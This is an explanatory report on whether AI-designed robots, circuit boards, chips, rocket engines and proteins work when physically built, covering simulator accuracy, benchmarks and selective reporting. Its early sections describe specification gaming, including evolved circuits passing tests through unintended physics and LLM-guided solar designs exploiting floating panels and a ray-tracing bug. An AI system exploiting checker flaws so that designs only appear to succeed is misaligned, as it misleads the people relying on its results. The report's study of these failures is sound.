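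Too much noise in the simulator also caused trouble. One controller relied on the extra noise to push it forwards, so the real robot jittered from side to side. The match between simulated and real behaviour averaged about 8 out of 10 with realistic noise, and between 5 and 7 with no noise or double the realistic amount. Jakobi and colleagues judged these scores by eye, with five runs for each noise level and task, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the two failures show why adding plenty of random variation to a simulator isn't a safe substitute for measuring the real amount.

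Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, avoided a simulator's mistakes by testing every candidate circuit on a real FPGA, using 100 of its logic cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. Each test took five seconds, and about 250,000 tests took two to three weeks. The final circuit worked perfectly, but not in a way an engineer would have chosen. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They were probably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

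When Thompson moved the circuit to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the same population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson's paper describes no test on a second chip, and the circuit worked across the whole 10°C range it had experienced during evolution. Later accounts tend to be more dramatic. Lehman's collection, for instance, reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on peculiarities of that chip. Still, the 7% drop shows that physical tests have a reality gap too, because a design that passes on one copy may perform worse on others. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures.

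A physical test can also have an incomplete specification. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved circuits on a real board to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without generating a signal. It had become a radio receiver that amplified emissions from nearby computers. The emissions were steady enough to pass the test, which lasted two milliseconds.

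When the checker is a neural network, its weak points are situations where it has little data, rather than bugs in its code. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues also describe, an agent learned to play the game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, but this doesn't work in the real game.

Such exploits still occur when language models are used in design. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model at Google to write and improve programs that generate solar-panel structures. A simulator traced sunlight through each structure and calculated how much energy it would collect in a day. The search soon found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung unsupported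 in mid-air. This was a gap in the specification, because the simulator calculated only light and did not check whether the panels were supported.

A second AI program, a coding agent, spotted the floating panels and wrote a check that every panel connects to the ground. The next high-scoring designs passed this check but exploited a bug in the ray-tracing software. They contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of each other. The software missed such narrow gaps and let light pass through solid panels, so several panels could collect the same light.

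After Brenner and colleagues patched the simulator again, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human design collected 2.9% more energy than that design. This gain is far smaller than those in the early results but much more plausible. The figure comes from a simulation of one June day in Boston and ignores the electrical losses that occur when connected panels receive different amounts of light. Brenner and colleagues did not build the structure, so its real output is unknown.

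## Can AI agents design machines that work, in simulation and when built?

AI agents can design simple machines that work, but they need to try many versions in a simulator first, and the simulator has to match reality. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agents designed small robots from toy parts. When the simulator used published data about the parts, none of the robots that passed in simulation worked on a real course. After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 66% of a new set of robots worked on a real course. Most other tests of AI design stop at the simulator, so their scores measure only how well AI can produce designs that pass in simulation.

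### Scores from simulators alone

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and analogue circuits. Many design problems have no single right answer. For example, many different controllers could keep a stirred tank at the right temperature. Each task therefore has a program that simulates the model's design, scores it out of 100, and passes it only if it meets every requirement. Each task also has a reference design that passes, which shows that the task is possible. Some tasks concern software, such as operating systems, so the scores aren't purely about physical artefacts.

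Each model tried each task three separate times without feedback, so each try was "one attempt" in the sense of a single output. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34% of the time, while the older GPT-4o passed 16%. No model passed any of the five analogue circuit tasks. Guo and colleagues examined three models' failures by hand. More than half of the errors were missing engineering knowledge or broken constraints, and at most 9% were arithmetic mistakes.

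Feedback helped a great deal in a second experiment, in which four models could revise each design after seeing its score, measurements and error logs. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60% after ten rounds. The analogue circuits still failed, so feedback is of little use when a model can't identify what to change.

These models are now old, and Guo and colleagues last updated their public leaderboard in June 2025. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on 92 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53 points out of 100 with a single answer, and 57 when it could write and run code. But these averages include partial credit for unusable designs, such as a bridge that meets only half its requirements, so they can't be compared with o3's pass rate.

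More recent tests show scores rising quickly. On the 85 engineering tasks in *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47% and 51%, depending on the agent software that ran it. The slightly older Claude Opus 5 scored 39% to 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 14%. Opus 5.5 also did part of the marking, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

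Higher benchmark scores don't always mean better design. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests computer-aided design (CAD), in which an engineer or an AI describes a part's exact shape to a computer. Opus 5.5 scored 61%, ten points more than Opus 5. But nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from reconstructing parts shown in engineering drawings, and the score for creating new parts rose by only 1.4 points. A part with the right shape can still break, so *CADEngBench* (2026) applies the same simulated loads to an AI-made part and a reference part, for example by fixing one end and pulling the other, and compares how they respond.

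### Four hundred CAD designs without a full pass

Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, checked only whether a design met its specification, without comparing it to a reference part. They wrote 50 specifications based on sources such as patents, engineering standards and student competitions. One calls for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, welded from steel tubes 25.4 mm across. Under simulated impacts, the stress in the tubes must stay below a set limit and the frame must move no more than 25 mm where the driver's helmet is. In a rollover, the frame must carry at least 1.5 times the expected load without buckling.

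The agents had to submit a complete CAD assembly, and a finite-element program then checked each requirement. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at two levels of reasoning effort, made 400 first attempts without seeing any simulation results. None of the designs met every requirement. On average, the best configuration for single parts met 33% of the requirements, and the best for assemblies met 15%. The agents made another 400 attempts after one round of feedback, and one design met every requirement.

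GPT-5.5 did better in a longer run that allowed up to ten attempts at each specification. It fully passed 9 of the 50 specifications and met 60.5% of the requirements on average. It also had extra help, including a planning step and pictures of the part from 21 angles. In the later rounds, the feedback gave the margin by which each requirement had failed instead of just a pass or fail. The run took 68 minutes per specification. More reasoning effort within a single attempt didn't reliably raise the score.

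The 400 failures make the designs look worse than they were. Three of the nine designs that eventually passed had mostly sound physics from the start, and failed at first only because their files lacked labels that the checker needed, such as one showing where to find the part's mass. Others needed changes to the design itself. For example, a steel column was too slender and failed in compression and bending. It passed after the agent turned it into a braced box with four uprights.

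An agent given ten attempts has more chances to succeed by luck, so these results don't isolate the effect of the simulator. *Physics-in-the-Loop*, which tested agents on mechanical parts, isolated it by comparing designs made with and without the simulator's feedback. The target was a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning that the material could take two to five times the highest stress in the part. With the simulator's feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) met the target. With feedback only on how the part looked, 6 of 27 (22%) did, and most of the other 21 were stronger than necessary. An agent that can't calculate the stress can still err on the side of safety by adding material, but the added weight matters more in a rocket than in a bracket.

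### Robots from a box of toy parts

In RoboBuilder, the MIT experiment, Nehme and colleagues went further and physically built every robot that passed its task in simulation. The agents had to design a robot that could cross an obstacle within a time limit and then stay upright for five seconds. They could use about 3,000 toy parts of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels, chains and motors.

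The ten obstacles were a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each had three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels allowed less time and had, for example, a steeper ramp or a wider gap. The robots had *open-loop control*, meaning they followed a fixed list of timed motor commands. They had no sensors, so a robot that slipped or drifted sideways couldn't correct itself.

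Four agents took part, running on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had one run at each of the 30 combinations of obstacle and level. A run allowed 30 simulations. If none passed, the agent got 30 more and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part it designed itself. A separate program rejected robots that were impossible to build, such as those with overlapping parts.

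The agents simulated 12,774 different robots in 16,427 runs, counting extra tasks such as making a robot lighter or faster. Nehme's team built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours.

In simulation, the agents succeeded on 98% of the level-1 tasks, 70% at level 2 and 48% at level 3. They needed both their engineering knowledge and the simulator. A random search and an evolutionary search, given the same parts and the same limit of 30 simulations but no engineering knowledge, passed no tasks. Even with 300 simulations per run, they succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs at level 1. When the models had to produce a design in a single call, with no simulator and no rule-checking program, Opus 5.5 passed 2 of the 30 tasks and the other three models passed 1 each. As an agent with a simulator, Opus 5.5 passed 24.

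Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, against 25% for Sonnet 5.5. An "idea" here means a group of similar designs, so a run could count even if its first version failed. Opus 5.5 needed a median of 8.5 simulations to pass. It usually started with a suitable kind of machine, then used the simulator to correct the details. All four agents worked mainly this way, and only about 4% of their steps from one simulated design to the next switched to a new concept.

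### From no working robots to two in three

The first version of the simulator combined published data about the parts with estimates. Nehme's team built 15 early designs that had passed in it and ran them on the real course 44 times, but none got across. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged. Fifteen robots is a small sample, but if the real pass rate had been above about 20%, at least one would probably have worked.

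An agent running on Opus 5.5 then corrected the simulator in two ways. First, it requested simple measurements, which people made on the physical parts. They tilted the course boards until a toy car slid, and hung bricks from joints until the joints gave way. A motor attached by four studs came off under a load of about 500 grams. The friction pins were less than a fifth as strong as assumed.

Second, the agent compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs, and adjusted the simulator's parameters or added missing effects, such as the peeling joints mentioned earlier. It set some videos aside for validation, and kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the outcomes in both the videos it was working from and those set aside.

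The corrected simulator gave the right outcome for 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of the 10 kept for validation. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the validation runs had helped to decide which changes to keep. A better test came from the new robots that the four agents designed with the corrected simulator:

| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Worked when built | Real pass rate | Working robots as share of tasks |
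|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 48% |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% | 20% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% | 48% |

The last column shows how often an agent given a task produced a working robot on the first build. It falls much faster than the real pass rate, because at higher levels fewer designs pass in simulation and a smaller share of those work when built. The level-3 real pass rate is based on only 19 robots, so the true figure could be from about 23% to 64%. A drop is still plausible, because a harder obstacle leaves less room for the simulator's errors.

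The agent that passed more tasks in simulation did not have a higher share of passing robots that worked when built. Of Opus 5.5's 24 passing robots, 15 worked (63%), compared with 11 of Sonnet 5.5's 16 (69%). These numbers are too small to rank the agents, and more of Opus 5.5's passes were at the hardest level. Opus 5.5 still produced more working robots because it passed more tasks in simulation.

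The 66% success rate falls between the one-build and tested-parts meanings of "one attempt". Nobody had built any of these 86 designs before, but the simulator was accurate because of 26 robots built earlier and tests of the same parts on the same kinds of obstacle. An agent that has only published data is in the position the team was in for its first 15 designs, none of which worked. A more carefully made first simulator might have done better, but the team learned what was wrong with theirs only by building robots.

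### What a second build added

The agents then had a chance to fix their failures. At levels 1 and 2, 18 of the 67 robots that passed in simulation had failed on the real course. Each robot's agent received videos of the failed tries alongside the simulation. It had to write down where the two diverged, and whether the design, the simulator or the builder was to blame. It could make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the correction made the old robot fail in simulation as it had on video. The new design had to pass the usual test and succeed in at least three of five simulations with slightly different motor strengths and other uncertain values.

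Opus 5.5, for instance, designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross the level-2 bumps, but in the video the wheels spun uselessly against a ridge. The agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck as well. It then replaced the wheels with rotating legs driven by worm gears, and the new robot crossed the real bumps.

The agents' redesigns worked in 13 of the 18 failed cases and failed again in four. In the remaining case, the agent found no new design that passed in simulation. Among tasks that had passed in simulation, the share with a working robot rose from 73% to 93%. When a robot had failed partway across, the agents usually replaced the mechanism that caused the failure, and all seven robots with a new mechanism worked.

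The first-attempt rate is still 73%, because the 93% includes second builds. A second, independent attempt at each failed task, with the same 73% chance of success, would also bring the total to about 93% (1 − 0.27²). But the failed tasks were probably harder than average, and a new design from an unchanged simulator would tend to repeat the same kind of mistake, so the videos probably helped. Nehme and colleagues report no comparison with agents that redesigned without the videos. They also tested each new robot on the course where the old one had failed, so the result shows that agents can recover from a known failure, but not that the lessons carry over to new obstacles.

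### One robot for all ten obstacles

The agents did much worse when one design had to meet many requirements at once, as real products usually must. Each agent had 300 simulations to design a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles at level 1. The robot's structure had to be 3D-printed, but it could use a different program for each obstacle. Every agent had passed at least nine of the ten obstacles with separate robots, but the single robots crossed only three to six in simulation and two to six on the real courses.

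The obstacles require conflicting designs. A robot that crosses bumps needs space underneath, one that crosses a narrow bridge needs its wheels close together, and one that hangs from a rope has to be light. Dividing the work between several agents, with a specialist for each obstacle and another agent to combine their designs, raised the best result to seven obstacles in simulation. Each version of this arrangement ran only once, so a difference of one obstacle could be due to chance.

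Two of the combined robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation. The simulator therefore sometimes rejected a robot that could do the job, and the real pass rate doesn't count this kind of error.

Another variant shows how hard it is to write down in advance what makes a machine work. Opus 5.5 had to list measurable requirements for the combined robot, such as its width and the space under it, and a program blocked any design that didn't meet them. This list was a much weaker check than the simulator. Of the 88 designs that met every requirement, 67 still failed in simulation, mostly because they got stuck.

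### How far the robot results apply

A robot counted as working if it succeeded once in up to three tries. This rule made only a modest difference at levels 1 and 2, where 68% of individual tries succeeded and 73% of robots counted as working. Most of the working robots were fairly reliable. Together, the 49 of them crossed 127 times in at most 147 tries, a success rate of at least 86%.

Hand assembly makes the agents' designs look somewhat worse than they were, because the team built each design only once and some failures could be the builder's fault. But no task rewarded designs that were easy to build. The median passing robot had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing robot with the fewest pieces for the same task, and would take about 80 minutes to assemble.

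The lack of sensors probably lowered the real pass rate too, because a robot that cannot detect a drift of a few millimetres cannot steer back and drives off the bridge. But sensors also add parts and software that can fail, so their net effect is uncertain.

The toy parts were a large advantage because they are mass-produced, with known shapes and weights. The robots are also small, slow and battery-powered, so their designers didn't have to deal with high temperatures, high pressures or metal that cracks after years of use. A rocket engine simulator has to model all of these accurately. The 66% is therefore weak evidence about engines or aircraft, and is probably too high an estimate for them if the simulator hasn't had a comparable round of correction.

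The rate may not even hold for the same robots after optimisation. When the agents tried to make their passing designs lighter, they typically cut the mass to 52–70% of the original, and when they tried to make them faster, the crossing time fell to 22–58% of the original. Nehme's team didn't build these versions, but more of the lightened robots would probably fail if built, because they have less margin for the simulator's errors.

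### Three soft robots that worked

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, also went from simulating AI designs to building them. They used GPT-5 to design continuum robots, which are flexible arms and fingers made of many small segments that bend when a motor pulls on a cord. The 14 tasks included pressing a button, grasping an object, crawling through a tunnel and opening drawers. Agents produced 15 designs for each task and revised each design up to eight times.

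A single direct request to GPT-5 almost never produced a robot that was stable in simulation. With revision, 96.2% of the designs were valid, meaning the simulation ran properly and the robot was a plausible machine of the right kind. Reinforcement learning then trained a controller for each valid robot, and 26.7% of the designs succeeded at their task. The success rate ranged from 79% for pressing a button to zero for brushing a wall with steady pressure.

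The gap between 96.2% and 26.7% probably comes from the feedback. The agents could see from the simulator whether a robot was stable, but not how well it did its job. In RoboBuilder, the agents could see how far each robot got and work on whatever had stopped it.

Chen and colleagues picked three high-performing designs, 3D-printed them and found that all three worked. This shows that such designs can work when built, but the success rate isn't comparable with RoboBuilder's 66%, because RoboBuilder's team built every robot that had passed its task. The three soft robots were also favourable cases, since all of them grasped or caught objects and each had a large base with plenty of room for motors.

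Some of the other designs that did well in simulation could not be built. Their cords passed through the robot's body, which the simulator allowed, or their motors were far more powerful than real ones of that size. The rules in RoboBuilder prevented most such mistakes by limiting its agents to the motors in the box and to connections that real parts allow.

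## Have AI-designed circuits and engines worked on the first build?

Makers have announced first physical tests of only a handful of AI-designed circuit boards, chips and rocket engines. Nearly all of them worked, but the makers chose which results to announce, and people did much of the design work. Most of the processors that AI agents designed with almost no human help exist only in simulation or on reprogrammable chips.

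### A computer that booted on the first try

Quilter, which sells software for designing circuit boards, tested its product by making a small Linux computer, which it called Project Speedrun. The computer has 843 components on two boards, according to Nijhawan (2026). One board holds the processor, memory and storage, and the other holds connectors, including those for a network and a screen.

Engineers design a circuit board in two stages. They first draw a schematic, which lists the parts and shows which pins connect, and then do the layout, which fixes the position of every part and the path of every copper track. Quilter's AI did only the layout. In an announcement published by I-Connect007, Quilter described the machine as the first computer designed by AI, but also explained that the work started from a schematic. VentureBeat reports that the computer also follows a reference platform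 from the chipmaker NXP, so a proven example of such a machine already existed.

Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the AI's layout passed the automatic design-rule check and that people then spent 38.5 hours cleaning it up, compared with a quoted 428 hours for a layout done entirely by hand. Nobody built the layout as it was before the clean-up, so the result doesn't show whether the AI's own version would have worked.

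The engineers first tested the connector boards with an NXP processor module that they knew worked, then plugged in their own. It started at once, ran its memory at full speed and loaded Linux. It also stayed stable while handling a camera, a display and a network connection at the same time. Several copies behaved the same way. Fast memory is usually the hardest part of such a board to get right, but the memory controller helped by automatically compensating for small imperfections in the tracks.

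Quilter also lists what it had not yet tested, including electromagnetic interference, long-term reliability and PCIe (a fast connection for add-on hardware). A board can boot perfectly and still emit too much radio noise to go on sale. The first build therefore worked in every way Quilter tested, but a full product specification would require more.

### Verkor's processor

A processor is a harder test of AI design, because the agent has to invent the logic as well as arrange it. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how an agent built by their company, Verkor, designed a simple processor called VerCore in 12 hours. People gave the agent manuals, design tools, 219 words of requirements and Spike, a program that imitates a correct processor of the same type. The agent wrote the circuit description, tested each block, ran whole programs on a simulation of VerCore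 and compared every result with Spike's.

This comparison revealed mistakes. A processor fetches the next few instructions before it has finished the current one, so when a program jumps elsewhere, the processor has to discard the instructions it has already fetched. An early version of VerCore didn't discard them, so the third value it stored was wrong. The agent traced the error back to the jump.

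The finished design runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, slightly below the required 1.6 GHz. When the requirements didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects still need to guide such systems.

They call VerCore ready for manufacture, but its layout is for ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs. Someone would have to redo the layout for a real factory before the chip could be made. Tom's Hardware noted that no physical chip existed. In July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that a version on an FPGA, or rewirable chip, was "fully operational". This tested the logic in hardware, but not the 1.48 GHz layout. An FPGA can also be reloaded at almost no cost, so it matters little whether the first build works.

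Some engineers objected that the models Verkor used were probably trained on published processors of the same type. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this objection. It matters for whether the agent could design something less familiar, though not for whether VerCore works. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives a partial answer by reporting that a newer version of the agent took about 80 hours to design VerTQ, a circuit that speeds up language models with a compression method announced only weeks earlier. The researchers knew of no existing hardware for that method.

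The simulation of VerTQ also left long inputs untested. With few servers available, the agent could simulate a language model reading only 64 tokens (pieces of text), although a server farm might have allowed around 32,000. The simulated hardware's answers differed slightly from those of the reference software, mostly because the hardware rounds numbers more coarsely. But one difference came from a design bug, a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent had to investigate each difference to find out whether rounding or a bug had caused it.

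Even a simple circuit can have too many possible input combinations to test them all. The same agent ran 918,000 tests on a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, so it tried about one in 20 trillion. The tests included known difficult cases, so they were much better than a random sample of that size, but they can't rule out a rare fault.

### What an FPGA can reveal

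FPGAs run much faster than detailed simulations, so they can expose faults that take a long time to appear. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents repeatedly improved a processor and measured it on an FPGA. One version, with a change to the circuit that predicts which instructions come next, ran normally for 237 rounds of a benchmark. It slowed down in round 238 and never recovered, so a shorter test would have missed the fault. The agents used the long run to find the fault and choose a fix. Their final processor completed 8,000 rounds in about 11 seconds and did 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published design in the comparison.

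Architect Labs, a startup in California, has also used an FPGA for its first AI-designed chip, Redwood, which runs AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), an AI system then produced everything below the specification in under two weeks, including the circuits, tests and some mathematical proofs. The design runs at 250 MHz.

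Architect Labs also says that Redwood would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using about 47% less power. This compares a measured Nvidia product with an estimate of how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). The company based the estimate on FPGA measurements but can't validate it until somebody makes the chip.

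Its next design, Frostbite, exists only in simulation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that AI agents devised a new kind of processor, with its own instruction set, after people had chosen the programs it should run well. Because detailed circuit simulation is slow, the agents tried out ideas on a model that ran about 200 times faster. The model's power estimates were initially wrong by up to almost 250%, but automatic corrections brought them within 5% of the circuit design's figures. Despite this agreement, both sets of figures will be wrong if they rely on the same wrong assumption about the factory's transistors.

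Two other Frostbite results shrank under stricter checks. An early calculation gave a clock speed of 800 MHz, but the finished layout reached 500 MHz. The design did 6.02 times as much work per unit of energy as a conventional processor core on the ten programs that the agents used to tune it, but 3.83 times as much on 15 programs that they kept aside until the end. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but one would expect a drop after the agents tried 58 changes and kept the 37 that scored well.

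When that article appeared, Redwood ran only on an FPGA, though Architect Labs planned to have TSMC manufacture it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small AI-designed chip that has gone further towards manufacture. One person directed a group of AI agents to design the chip, prove properties of it and submit it to a shared manufacturing run within five weeks. The project began in July 2026 and the paper appeared in August, before finished chips could have come back.

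An older project produced a working chip. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) used a search method, not a language model, to work out a processor's logic from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The search took under five hours. The manufactured processor ran Linux, but it was only about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the most advanced chip among these cases, and it exists in physical form. OpenAI designed it with the chipmaker Broadcom to run language models, and sent it for manufacture in November 2025. AI had a smaller role in its design than in VerCore's. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process", while Broadcom contributed expertise in turning designs into silicon. The clearest example is in the arithmetic circuits, where AI helped make the unit that multiplies matrices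 10% smaller than a human design, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

The first manufactured version of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip worked. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that all the published results came from this version, called A0. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. Language models did about as well on a set of mathematics problems when running on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips, which suggests that the chip calculates correctly. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. This calculation used each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, although it drew no more than 550 watts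 in the tests.

It is less clear whether this counts as first-silicon success, which also requires the first version to go into production. By August 2026, a second version of Jalapeño, B0, was at the factory. Shan and colleagues describe B0 as improving work per watt by about 25%, not as fixing a fault. It also makes the chip's activity easier to record. OpenAI was then still qualifying the chip for production, with deployment due to start by the end of 2026. If the production chips are B0, Jalapeño will count as a respin even though its first version worked.

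Jalapeño's development time is also a weak measure of what AI contributed. OpenAI says it took nine months from initial design to manufacture. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hire, and they credit money, practical design choices and a strong team as well as AI.

### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with Noyron, a program that news reports often call AI. Noyron calculates a complete shape from a specification, using physical laws, engineering rules and manufacturing limits that people have written into it. A language model does not work this way, so Noyron's record shows what software can do with built-in engineering knowledge but is little evidence of whether a language model has that knowledge.

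The first engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen in June 2024. According to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, it worked on the first try and passed every test. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), by AEL, the British company that runs the test site, confirms a long burn at a thrust of 5 kilonewtons, enough to lift about half a tonne, but doesn't mention whether this was the first try.

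In December 2024 the company fired an aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. Aerospikes are harder to design, partly because the spike sits in the hot gas and needs cooling. TCT Magazine reported that this engine also fired on the first attempt. One company printed it in a copper alloy, a second removed the loose powder, a research institute heat-treated it, and a university team prepared it for the test. Any of these steps could have caused a failure, so the success is evidence of the quality of their work as well as of Noyron's design.

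A later series of tests fired two methane-burning engines, one of them an aerospike. Temperatures and pressures were within the expected ranges, but the engines didn't start and stop as smoothly as the company wanted. TCT Magazine reported that the company would add a new ignition system to improve this, especially for the aerospike. None of the announced firings ended in the loss of an engine, and this problem was the closest any of them came to a failure. Starting and stopping are among the riskiest moments for a rocket engine, so although the aerospike's first firing proved that it could run, the engine still wasn't shown to be ready for flight.

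These successes aren't comparable with the first flights of new rockets, roughly half of which fail, because an engine on a test stand doesn't have to steer, separate from another stage or survive a launch. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026) announced that a manufacturer in Shanghai had printed a Noyron aerospike with a thrust of 200 kilonewtons, 40 times that of the first engine. The company wants it for the upper stage of its own rocket and planned to fire it later in the year, which would be a harder test.

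### The more AI designed, the less anyone has built

| Design | What the AI or program did | What people supplied | What exists | Result of physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun | board layout | schematic, parts, 38.5 hours of clean-up | two circuit boards | first build worked; some tests still to do |
| Jalapeño | parts of the circuits and of the checking | the rest of the design | manufactured chip | first version worked; second version followed |
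| LEAP 71 kerosene engine | complete shape | rules in the program, specification | printed engine | fired on first try |
| LEAP 71 aerospike | complete shape | rules in the program, specification | printed engine | fired on first try; rough starts and stops |
| 2023 processor | logic of the processor | examples of correct behaviour | manufactured chip | ran Linux |
| VerCore | logic and layout | 219 words, reference simulator | FPGA version | logic works |
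| Redwood | everything below the specification | specification | FPGA version | logic works |
| Frostbite | instruction set, logic and layout | choice of programs | simulation | none |

The recent circuits that have been manufactured are those in which AI did less of the work. Designs done almost entirely by agents have been tested no further than an FPGA, largely because of cost. A circuit board is cheap to make, but masks for an advanced chip are expensive, and few companies would pay for them to try out a design that no experienced engineer had worked through. The 2023 processor is a modest exception. There is still no public case of a modern, complex chip that AI agents designed on their own and that worked the first time it was manufactured.

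Accurate models and generous margins probably matter more to the success of a first build than standard parts do. Standard parts whose models people have already compared with reality may explain some of the successes. Speedrun, for example, used common components in a familiar arrangement. But the toy robots built at MIT also had standard parts, and the first ones all failed because the simulator modelled those parts inaccurately. LEAP 71's engines suggest that standard parts aren't always necessary, because each engine was a new shape printed in metal.

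Accurate models aren't sufficient either. Human chip designers build with standard circuit elements that the factory has already measured, and most of their chips still need a second version. Good physical models can predict whether a signal will arrive in time, but not whether the designer specified the right one. When the processor on the FPGA slowed down in round 238, the hardware was working exactly as designed. The explanation fits boards and simple machines, where most of the risk is physical, better than processors, where much of the risk lies in the logic.

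### Successes that companies announce and failures they don't

These cases can't establish a success rate, because companies have little reason to publicise a board that didn't boot. Suppose that a share *s* of first builds work, and that companies announce a fraction *a* of their successes and *b* of their failures. Then

share of announced builds that worked = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If only 30% of first builds work, and companies announce 80% of successes but 5% of failures, then 87% of the announced builds will be successes. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how selective reporting can make a poor success rate look good. It also makes it hard to test explanations for the successes, because many failed boards may also have used standard parts and well-validated models.

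Even without this bias, the sample is tiny. On a generous count, Speedrun, Jalapeño and LEAP 71's first two engines are four successes in four first builds. If the true success rate were 47%, four out of four would still happen about one time in 20.

The MIT robot experiment avoids the problem because the team built every robot that passed its task and reported all the failures. Companies can do something similar by announcing a build before they test it, as with LEAP 71's large aerospike, Redwood's planned manufacture at TSMC and the chip that one person submitted with AI agents. These results will be more informative than another announced success because a failure or a long silence would be easy to notice.

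## How often do AI-designed molecules and materials work when first tested?

In the larger studies of 2025 and 2026, about 15% to 50% of AI-designed proteins attached to their intended targets when laboratories first tested them. These rates are more reliable than the record for circuits and engines, because protein designers usually order designs in batches and count the failures. But attaching to a target is only the first thing a medicine has to do, and the later tests take years. In the best-known experiment on new materials, 36 of the 58 attempted compounds are confirmed successes, after a long dispute over what the experiment had made.

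### Why protein designers can count their failures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a designer can write it as a string of letters and send it to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. A new protein design needs no new tools, whereas a new chip design needs its own masks. Designers can therefore order dozens of proteins at once and get a separate result for each. The *hit rate* is the share that pass the laboratory test. It covers only the property tested, and the designs have usually passed several computer checks before anyone orders them.

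That property is usually binding. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it. A typical AI system generates shapes that fit against part of the target protein, picks amino acids that should fold into each shape, and uses a structure-prediction program to estimate which designs will attach. The designs may be antibodies (Y-shaped immune proteins), smaller antibody fragments such as *nanobodies*, or even simpler *miniproteins*.

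Laboratories measure binding strength as roughly the concentration of the designed protein needed to occupy half of the target molecules, so a lower number means tighter binding. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that researchers often count anything below 1 micromolar (1,000 nanomolar) as a success, although most drugs bind far more tightly and a protein near that limit probably wouldn't work as a treatment.

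### Hit rates in 2025 and 2026

Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a test on 52 targets, none of which had an antibody structure in the main public database. For each target, the company's model, Chai-2, designed nanobodies or other antibody fragments, with up to 20 of each type. In one round of tests, 109 of 701 designs (16%) bound their target, and 26 of the 52 targets got at least one binder. With earlier methods, rarely more than 0.1% of designs bound.

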